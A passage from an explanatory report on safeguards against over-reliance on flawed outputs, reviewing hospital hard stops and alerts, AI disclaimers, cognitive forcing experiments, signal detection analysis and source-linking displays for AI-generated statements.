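| Every session, 4.0 seconds | 31 | 1.3 |

Counting errors requires the same care. In the Boston study, the rate for patients without photographs was 186 per 100,000 orders but 474 per 100,000 sessions, for the same department over the same period. One lapse can also put several orders in the wrong record. If every lapse affected all the orders in an average session of 3.6, re-entry would prevent fewer separate lapses, and preventing each one would again take nearly eight hours.

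Green and colleagues estimated that their dialog box took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each event it prevented. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it added only about two minutes per shift, so doctors may hardly have noticed the extra time.

These figures are for preventing near misses, which the clinician would have corrected within minutes anyway. If errors that reach the patient are a hundred times rarer, and re-entry reduces them by the same proportion, then at two hours of typing per near miss, preventing one of these errors would take about 200 hours. That time might be worth spending to prevent a fatal overdose, but not to prevent a needless blood test.

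Patient photographs compare well on cost and doctors' time. Salmasian and colleagues reported spending less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories, and expected maintenance and replacement to cost about $1,000 a year. The hospital also had to train and supervise registration staff, but doctors spent no extra time.

A check takes less time per error prevented when errors are more common. If the wrong-patient rate were ten times higher, re-entry once a session would take about 13 minutes per error prevented instead of two hours. A check on AI output could therefore be worth much more effort than a check on patient identity, if the output is wrong often enough. It would also need more effort, since finding and reading a judgment takes far longer than typing someone's initials.

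### A hard stop on two drugs

A re-entry prompt slows every order but still lets the doctor place it, whereas a hard stop blocks the order, and a patient may go without treatment if the block is wrong. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania saw this happen in a randomized trial, published in 2010, of a hard stop against prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so the researchers had chosen a strong case for a block.

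*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a window that appeared when a clinician tried to order one of two drugs for a patient already taking the other. It said the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa", meaning the antibiotic. To get past it, the clinician had to either phone a pharmacist or enter in the window that the antibiotic was for preventing pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". Clinicians in the control group saw no window. Instead, a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as was already the hospital's practice.

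With the block in place, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

But four patients in the group with the block had their treatment delayed or missed, a substantial number given that the alerts in this group concerned only 52 patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months. Before the trial began, the board had been so sure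 the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave a control group without it.

The message's wording may have contributed. It directed clinicians to the pharmacy if they urgently needed the antibiotic, but told those who wanted to start warfarin only to stop the antibiotic first. A phone call could override the block for either drug, but a clinician who relied on the message might not have known that.

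The trial did not measure how many bleeds the block prevented, so Strom and Schinnar could not say whether it did more good than harm. The hospitals kept using calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

Other hard stops have done better. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports on Yale researchers' 2018 review of 32 articles. Most of the studies found improvements, including fewer allergic reactions to drugs and less unnecessary scanning for back pain. Four studies compared a hard stop with a soft stop, an interruption the user can override, and the hard stop worked better in three. None compared how often the two types harmed patients, so the question from the Pennsylvania trial remains open.

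### Alerts that are usually wrong

Most hospital alerts are much easier to dismiss than the warfarin block, and doctors often dismiss them. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* describes a review of 17 papers in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a more recent review by the US government research agency AHRQ, cites a range of 46% to 96%.

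A high override rate may reflect good judgment rather than negligence. AHRQ cites a review of 17 studies in which the share of alerts that were clinically relevant ranged from 8% to 83%. If only 8% of a system's alerts are relevant, a perfect doctor would override the other 92%. But a doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would also be right 92% of the time, and would rarely see a reason to stop. Alert fatigue is thought to develop this way, as people learn from many false alarms that the next one is probably false too.

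The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common errors are as well as on how good the software is. Suppose a program catches 90% of bad orders and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If one order in five is bad, about 82% of its alerts will be correct. If one in a hundred is bad, only about 15% will be, because there are far more good orders to flag by mistake. The same is true of programs that check AI drafts. As fabrications in those drafts become rarer, a larger share of the warnings will be false unless the checking improves too, and users will have more reason to ignore warnings, including the correct ones.

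Using more information about the patient can improve alerts. AHRQ describes a study that ran two commercial alert systems on the same patients. The one that used details from each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at catching real problems. For instance, an alert about a drug that strains the kidneys is more useful if it takes the patient's kidney test results into account.

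The evidence for alert fatigue is weak, although the idea is well known. AHRQ rates the evidence that clinicians override many alerts as moderate, but the evidence on fatigue as very low. Override rates alone cannot establish fatigue. Researchers would have to show that the same people become more likely to dismiss a correct alert after seeing many false ones.

Alerts that are often overridden can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, and 58 of them (84%) reported better prescribing. The randomized trials, which were more rigorous, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the studies that relied on comparisons over time (50 of 56). Most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and few examined patient outcomes. One of the eight successful trials tested the warfarin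 block, which improved prescribing by the trial's own measure even though the ethics board stopped the trial.

### Ways around a stop

When people cannot dismiss a stop, they may find a way around it. In their review *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2022), Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers trace such workarounds to mismatches between the steps built into the software and the way staff prefer to work. A workaround often looks helpful to the person using it because it gets the job done, but it can put patients at risk.

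TechTarget describes several examples from the Yale review. One hospital put a hard stop in its note template to make doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy, such as cure or symptom relief. Recording did not improve, because doctors avoided the template. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a block. In a third, doctors had to complete a pain assessment, and many "chose the fastest way through the module", even when this produced contradictory records.

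A false entry is worse than a missing one because the next reader may believe it. Readers can see from a blank pain field that nobody recorded an assessment, but if the field is compulsory and someone fills it in at random, the record will show an assessment that may never have happened, much like an examination invented by an AI tool. Safeguards that require hurried people to enter text can therefore introduce false statements.

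Faulty software can create problems even when staff cooperate. In the emergency department project that tested re-entry of initials and birth year, the prompt was meant for one department but became active throughout the hospital, so technicians had to remove it and start again. Testing also showed that some orders went through without any prompt. Another fault blocked doctors who had once entered the wrong details from placing orders for that patient for the rest of the visit, so a typing mistake could have stopped a doctor from ordering urgent treatment.

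### Where a hard stop makes sense

These results support using hard stops rarely, and for specific errors that software can recognize reliably. One study in the Yale review attributed doctors' acceptance of its hard stops to how rarely they appeared. Rarity matters less for a routine step that takes a few seconds. Green's dialog box appeared in every ordering session and still helped after two years, perhaps because it was quick to answer and did not imply that anyone had made a mistake. A ten-minute check would be much harder to repeat on every document, so it would suit cases where errors are common or very harmful.

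A stop also needs a way around it for emergencies, since even the warfarin block, which covered an unusually dangerous combination, had legitimate exceptions. The message should explain how to get past the stop in every situation where it can appear, and anyone whose approval is required must be available when the work happens. If getting past the stop is too easy, doing so may become routine, but in the warfarin trial clinicians could get past the window by typing that the antibiotic was for preventing pneumonia, and they did so only seven times.

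Finally, somebody has to look for harm, because a drop in the targeted error can hide it. The Pennsylvania researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That measure did not distinguish a doctor who avoided a dangerous combination from one who gave up on a drug the patient needed. The researchers found the delays because they also checked every month for patients who had gone without treatment.

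## Warnings, delays and asking people to think first

Hard stops suit the few errors that software can reliably recognize. Most AI tools use milder measures, which encourage users to look harder at the output but still let them accept it. The mildest is a line of text such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Stronger measures add friction, often through cognitive forcing, such as holding back the AI's answer for half a minute or asking users for their own answer first.

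### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, all written to include signs of two diagnoses, and chose between the two. After each choice, the screen showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and the student could then switch. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info".

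Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect, since the notice could plausibly have cut the odds of switching to about half or raised them to about two and a half times. The researchers suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. In earlier research on advice, people moved on average 30% of the way towards an adviser's view, but these students moved only 15%.

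A notice might do more for people who believe most of what a chatbot produces, though Steven Schwartz relied on court cases ChatGPT had invented when its homepage carried a similar notice. The trial also could not show whether the notice helps people reject errors, because the diagnostic cases were ambiguous and neither diagnosis was clearly wrong. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those shown the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. Those shown the notice may have read more closely, but the difference could also be due to chance.

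A disclaimer did better in an experiment with 400 online participants, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for about half the advice to be bad. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

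On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from bad advice switched to it 56% of the time without the reminder and 44% with it. With the reminder, people also followed good advice slightly more often, 71% of the time instead of 66%, though that difference could be due to chance. On the jars, the reminder did not clearly improve judgment. The improvement on logic is based on only two questions. Bo and colleagues had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could check the advice only by going back over its argument.

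Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues researchers have tried. They describe one experiment in which a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, and it helped them find errors in a study covering three kinds of task. For example, a lawyer who reads that a tool often invents page numbers knows to check the page numbers, whereas "check important info" could apply to every line of a brief.

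Training is another way to warn people, but there is little evidence on how well it works. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free suggestions. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial could not show whether it helped. Some of the gap may also be because the error-free suggestions helped the other group, rather than because the errors did harm.

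### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

Experiments on cognitive forcing with AI began with Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each AI suggestion and instead follow or ignore the tool based on a general view of how good it is. If so, explanations may do little to expose errors, because users treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

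The experiment analyzed 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a statement of how confident it was, and some had no AI. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

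- **Answer first.** Participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise.
- **Wait.** A message stated that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On request.** The suggestion stayed hidden unless the participant clicked a button to see it.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so wrong advice still did considerable harm. For the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that chance could explain. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives designers no reason to prefer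 having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

Across all the questions, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without. Since they did better with forcing functions when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The drop, calculated from the averages, was from about 72% to about 67%.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were small enough to be chance. The correlations showed a clearer trade-off. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses an interface by its customers' ratings could therefore pick one with which they miss more errors.

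### Partial explanations, hints and questions

Later experiments tried other ways to make people think. De Jong, Paananen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, withheld part of the AI's explanation so that users would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with links of different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each AI suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

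Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanations, but full explanations reduced it more, possibly because these tasks were easy to check. Someone who can see every step of a proposed route can add up the distances, which is harder when some steps are hidden. But in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while people relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources.

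Bo and colleagues tested two designs besides the disclaimer. One highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The other gave arguments for an answer without stating it, so participants had to draw the conclusion themselves. On the logic questions, both reduced how often people followed bad advice, from 56% to 38% with highlighting and 37% with the implied answer. People also followed good advice less often, down from 66% to 52% with highlighting and 58% with the implied answer, although these drops could be due to chance.

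Highlighted words are not necessarily false, because a model can give a word a low probability when several synonyms would fit equally well. Participants who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. The implied answer took the most time. On the jars, people who got it spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people with plain advice did. Every group in this experiment had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, yet people still followed bad advice more than half the time on the logic questions.

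Professionals increasingly review AI output that is longer than a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI tool produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. A second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed".

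People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". Participants nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful.

The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for the task and for differences between participants, contradicts the first. People who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, and tasks with planted errors appear easier to judge instead of harder. Both reversals would occur if the two analyses used opposite codes for right and wrong answers. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is poor evidence on either question.

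Of these experiments, the one in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to professional drafting. Thirty-four employees of a large multinational answered questions about staff benefits and travel, using a company document and a reply drafted by AI. Each did eight tasks, and in four of them the draft contained claims with no basis in the document. Half the tasks also included an extra step. Depending on their group, participants wrote a reply before seeing the draft, read the document first, or saw highlights on the passages most similar to the draft.

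The fabricated drafts lowered the quality of the final replies from 5.77 to 4.34 on a scale built from six yes-or-no questions. None of the extra steps significantly reduced this drop, though with so few participants the study could have missed a modest benefit. The tasks with fabricated drafts may also have been harder in other ways.

Some participants kept false AI text even though they had the correct information. In one reply, a participant told an employee that a corporate card was fine for a personal hotel stay, then explained that such bookings should go on a personal card. People who answer first in a multiple-choice experiment must then choose between their own answer and the AI's, but in a written document they can keep both. A doctor could likewise write her own findings and then paste in an AI-drafted paragraph that contradicts them.

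### Who benefits

"Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split their participants at the middle score. Among those who enjoyed thinking more, forcing functions cut the rate of accepting a wrong ingredient suggested by the AI from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. This second group accepted the AI's errors less often even without them, largely because they made more mistakes of their own.

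The evidence that keen thinkers benefited more is mixed. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient much more often with the forcing designs, rising from 8% to 29% among the keen thinkers and from 9% to 26% among the others. On the whole task, which included the replacement, only the keen thinkers improved significantly. Their trust and preference ratings for the forcing designs also fell, while the other group's barely changed.

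De Jong and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition gained more from explanations. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) treats this difference as a challenge for any design that relies on users to reflect. Employers may therefore find that friction helps least with the staff who are least inclined to check AI output.

Experience with AI may matter too. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI tools were less likely to revise their first impression of the output. They may have been complacent, or their first impressions may have been better, but the result does not show which.

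### Does friction improve judgment or just make people wary?

The main objection to friction is that it may make people accept less of everything, without helping them tell good output from bad. Signal detection theory, a way of analyzing decisions made under uncertainty, can separate the two effects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. They start from two rates. The hit rate (H) is the share of right answers that a person accepts. The false alarm rate (F) is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, which is the usual measure of overreliance. Two further quantities follow from them:

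d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, and is zero if they accept both equally often. The second, c, measures their general leaning, and is negative if they tend to accept answers and positive if they tend to reject them.

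Suppose an AI tool gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. At first the user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. After the designers add friction, the user accepts 64 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones.

| | Without friction | With friction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
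| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| d′ | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| c | −1.08 | −0.29 |

Overreliance falls from 70% to 40%, but the user makes fewer correct decisions than before because they reject 12 more right answers and only 6 more wrong ones. This would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance. The value of d′ hardly changes, because the user has become more likely to reject answers in general but no better at spotting errors.

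The results for the bean jars were very similar. With the implied answer, people followed bad advice less often (57% of the time, down from 85%), but they also followed good advice less often (67%, down from 91%). These rates count any move towards the advice as following it, and they give a d′ of 0.30 without the intervention and 0.26 with it.

Bo and colleagues judge appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio can rise even when the user has not become better at telling good advice from bad, as in the invented example, where it rises from 1.36 to 2.

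Other results fit the objection less well. On the logic questions, the published rates give a d′ of 0.26 for plain advice, 0.36 with highlighting, 0.53 with the implied answer and 0.70 with the disclaimer. All four are low, and they come from too few answers to rank the designs with confidence. In the meal experiment, forcing reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right. That suggests some improvement in judgment as well as greater wariness.

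Friction is poorly suited to people who already reject too much AI advice. Berger and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 judgments in ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. They were weak at telling right answers from wrong ones (a d′ of about 0.4) and clearly leaned towards rejection. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, more wariness would probably have lowered accuracy. Explanations did not consistently help people tell good advice from bad.

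The researchers propose that the person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decide when they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also caught fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the advice directly rejected it 80% of the time. That would be a serious drawback where a single invented court case can lead to sanctions. It is also unclear how the method would work for a brief or a visit note, which contains many statements instead of one yes-or-no answer.

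The employees who answered benefits questions were much better at telling good output from bad. They used 92% of the accurate drafts and 13% of the fabricated ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the employees probably did better partly because they had the company document next to the draft and instructions to check the draft against it.

Thinking harder may not expose fabricated content. People can't use reasoning alone to determine whether a court decided a particular case, as they could to solve a logic puzzle.

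### What a missed fabrication costs

Supporters of friction can reply that counting correct decisions gives both kinds of error equal weight. A lawyer who rejects a genuine case may need ten minutes to find another, while one who files an invented case may face sanctions. Suppose a missed fabrication does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection. In the example, the user without friction misses 14 fabrications and needlessly rejects 4 right answers, for a total harm of 14 × 10 + 4 = 144. With friction, the user makes more mistakes (8 missed fabrications and 16 needless rejections), but the total harm is a third lower, at 8 × 10 + 16 = 96.

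Friction prevents 6 missed fabrications but causes 12 needless rejections, so it is worthwhile if a missed fabrication does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection. That calculation leaves out the time the friction itself takes. The saving of 48 units, spread over 100 answers, is equivalent to about half a needless rejection per answer. If a needless rejection takes ten minutes of the lawyer's time, the extra step must take less than about five minutes per answer to be worthwhile.

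The calculation also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 2 answers in 100 were wrong and the user's acceptance rates stayed the same, friction would prevent 0.6 missed fabrications and cause 14.7 needless rejections. For friction to be worthwhile, a missed fabrication would have to do about 25 times as much harm as a needless rejection. As AI tools become more accurate, the case for slowing down every answer weakens, except where an error could be disastrous.

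Rejecting good advice can also do harm, as when a doctor ignores a correct warning about a dangerous drug combination. But accepting it sometimes brings little benefit. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it above that of students who saw none. If that holds more widely, bad explanations harm beginners more than good ones help them, and friction suits beginners better than the count of correct decisions suggests.

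An interface can also add friction only where an error is likely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the cases where it should most improve the decision, and Ashktorab and colleagues suggest using it when the AI's confidence is not high. Suppose software in the example flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones, and adds friction only to those. On average the user would accept 74.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, making 85 correct decisions, more than with no friction or with friction everywhere. The total cost would be about 100, close to the 96 for friction everywhere, with a quarter of the interruptions.

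The improvement comes from the software's ability to find likely errors that the user can't. A model's confidence may be a poor guide to these errors, because invented claims are often worded as firmly as facts. The calculation also assumes that people treat unflagged answers as they did before. They might take the missing flag as a sign that an answer is safe.

### Repeated use

These experiments were short. The meal study took participants 15 minutes on average, and the LSAT and jar study took about ten. The employees spent half an hour on their eight tasks, and the people reviewing plans spent about an hour. By contrast, a lawyer may see the same notice several times a day for years. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer might stop working as people learn to ignore it, much as clinicians may come to dismiss alerts that seldom matter. They suggest varying when it appears or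 showing it only where errors are especially common.

In hospitals, the short wait before confirming a patient's identity still helped after two years, while the warfarin block lost some of its effect within months. Neither measure involved AI output, in which readers often cannot recognize errors from memory.

An extra step could also affect what people do on tasks where it does not appear. In the employee study, people whose extra step was to write their own reply first used the AI's text in 61% of the tasks without that step, compared with 42% for the highlighting group. The difference could be due to chance, but Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who found the step tiring made up for it by relying on the AI when they could. If so, lawyers who must draft their own argument first on major filings might check the AI's work less on minor ones.

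No long-term trial appears to have tested a warning, a delay or an answer-first step for AI output in professional work, so it is unknown whether the benefits in these experiments would last for months. People may keep completing a step long after they have stopped thinking about it.

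## Showing the source of each AI statement

Provenance display is meant to make AI statements easier to check by showing which source passage each one came from. For example, a lawyer can open the judgment to check whether a court decided a case. If the passage is one click away, the user can compare it with the statement in seconds. How much this helps depends on how precise the link is, whether it leads to the right place, and whether users open it.

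### From a reference list to the exact passage

Suppose an AI tool summarizes a patient's records and states that she stopped taking a blood thinner in March. The simplest display is a list of references at the end, but the doctor must then work out which document mentions the blood thinner. A link on each sentence takes the doctor to the right document, but the doctor may still have to read thirty pages of it. A link on each phrase lets the doctor click "in March" and go straight to the line with the date. The strictest version allows the tool to show only text copied from the source, so the doctor reads the words of the colleague who stopped the drug.

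Chatbot designers have tried several ways to show sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interview participants three designs. In one, a bubble marked "Researched" sat under the answer and opened to show how many sources the chatbot had consulted. In the other two, clicking on a citation or a highlighted phrase opened an excerpt from the web page. An excerpt lets users compare the answer with text from the source, rather than only showing them that research took place.

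*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. An ordinary reference list often lets readers answer only the first, and not always reliably. The display has to link each claim to a passage for readers to answer the second, and it has to give details about the source, such as its date and which patients were studied, for them to answer the third.

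### How software makes the links

Most tools that cite sources first search for documents that match the user's question, then give them to a language model along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, to an open-book exam. Because the software supplies the documents, it can link to real ones. But the model still writes its own sentences, and it may misread a document or add something from its training. The search can also return the wrong document. Most search systems look for similar wording, so they may return a legal rule that applies only in another state or is no longer in force.

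Giving an AI system good documents doesn't guarantee citations that a reader can check. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes two systems that received much the same medical sources, one of which was built to keep track of its evidence. The other produced no verifiable citations, and neither did a model working without the documents.

Another method is to generate the text first and find the sources afterwards. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarize a medical note, split the summary into small claims, and pick out the passage in the note that matched each claim. The links therefore show which passage the model later picked as the closest match, rather than where the claim came from. Medical experts found 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Wrong links arose mostly where the summary contained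 a hallucination, since the software may attach a false claim to the nearest related passage. A reader who opens that passage may notice the contradiction, but one who sees only that a link exists may feel reassured.

A third method uses attention weights, which set how much each earlier piece of text influences a language model's next word. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) averages these weights across the whole model and assigns each new word to the source sentence with the most weight. If enough words in an output sentence point to the same source sentence, the software cites it. The method scored over 92% on radiology reports and 88% on conversations between doctors and patients, on a measure that penalizes wrong or missing citations. A heavy weight suggests that the model drew on a passage, but the model may still have misstated it. If it changes "denies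 chest pain" to "reports chest pain", the citation may still point to the original line.

The same attention weights can be used to score sentences and flag doubtful ones, because attention tends to spread thinly when nothing in the source supports what the model is writing. With a model trained on medical data, 61.7% of the output was faithful to the source, and withholding the lowest-scoring 20% raised that share to 72.6%. If those percentages count sentences, about 16 of every 20 withheld sentences were unfaithful, but so were about 22 of the 80 that remained. With a general-purpose model, the score was only slightly better than guessing.

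### When a check is worth the time

A simple inequality explains why an easy link might change behavior when a warning doesn't. A rational user checks a statement when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the statement is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose a statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 90% of errors, and an error that gets through costs the user an hour. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 60, or about 1.1 minutes. She will skip a three-minute database search but open a link that takes 20 seconds.

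| Chance of error | Value of a check | Three-minute search | 20-second link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.4 minutes | Worth it | Worth it |
| 2% | 1.1 minutes | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 0.5% | 16 seconds | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The inequality simplifies a framework from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose whether to overrely on AI by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, which people could solve with little effort. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people who received one accepted fewer wrong answers. Overreliance also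 fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money.

The bottom row of the table shows that a more accurate model can leave more errors in the finished document. In 1,000 statements, a 2% error rate produces 20 errors, and a user who opens every link catches 18 and misses two. At 0.5% there are only five errors, but opening the links is no longer worth the user's time, so all five remain. Not checking is still a sensible choice for her, because she saves more than five hours and loses only three to the three extra errors. But L includes only her own loss, so it leaves out most of the harm if a patient gets the wrong drug or a client loses a case.

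She also has to know the error rate, which is harder to measure when errors are rare. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related result about auditing whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Halving the error rate roughly quadruples the minimum number of test cases needed for an audit precise enough to be useful.

Other readers have to check the same document. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to do the work again. A good link therefore saves time for the partner who signs a brief, the opponent who answers it and the judge who decides. They benefit only if the link stays in the text when the drafter copies it out of the AI tool. Where a court requires hyperlinked citations, the link has to be kept.

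### Sources, explanations and highlighted figures

Kim and colleagues tested sources and explanations separately. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to real, relevant web pages, or with both. The table shows the share of answers people accepted and d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones. d′ was calculated for this report from those shares.

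| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values arise because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers seemed more plausible than the true ones. With sources alone, people went from doing worse than guessing to doing slightly better. They accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, a combination that friction often fails to produce. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to verify, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. Chatbots usually give both sources and an explanation, and when people saw both, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when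 they saw only the answer.

More precise links had a larger effect in a smaller study. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked 20 people about medical notes and their AI summaries, and chose some questions on which the summary contained a real hallucination. The links let readers hover over a phrase in the summary to highlight the matching passage in the note. People answered 70% of the hallucination questions correctly with the links and 12.5% without, which works out to 28 of 40 answers against 5 of 40. They also took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. When the summary was accurate, they answered 90% correctly with the links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

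The questions directed participants to the disputed points, so the study measured how much links help someone who is already checking, not whether a busy reader would start checking. Participants without links felt about as confident in their answers as those with links, so the people who missed the errors had little sense that they needed help.

Other evidence suggests that good links save time. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* reports that its evidence-tracking system cut verification time by roughly 50% to 64%. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who often relied on summaries with links to the source documents reviewed charts faster and just as accurately.

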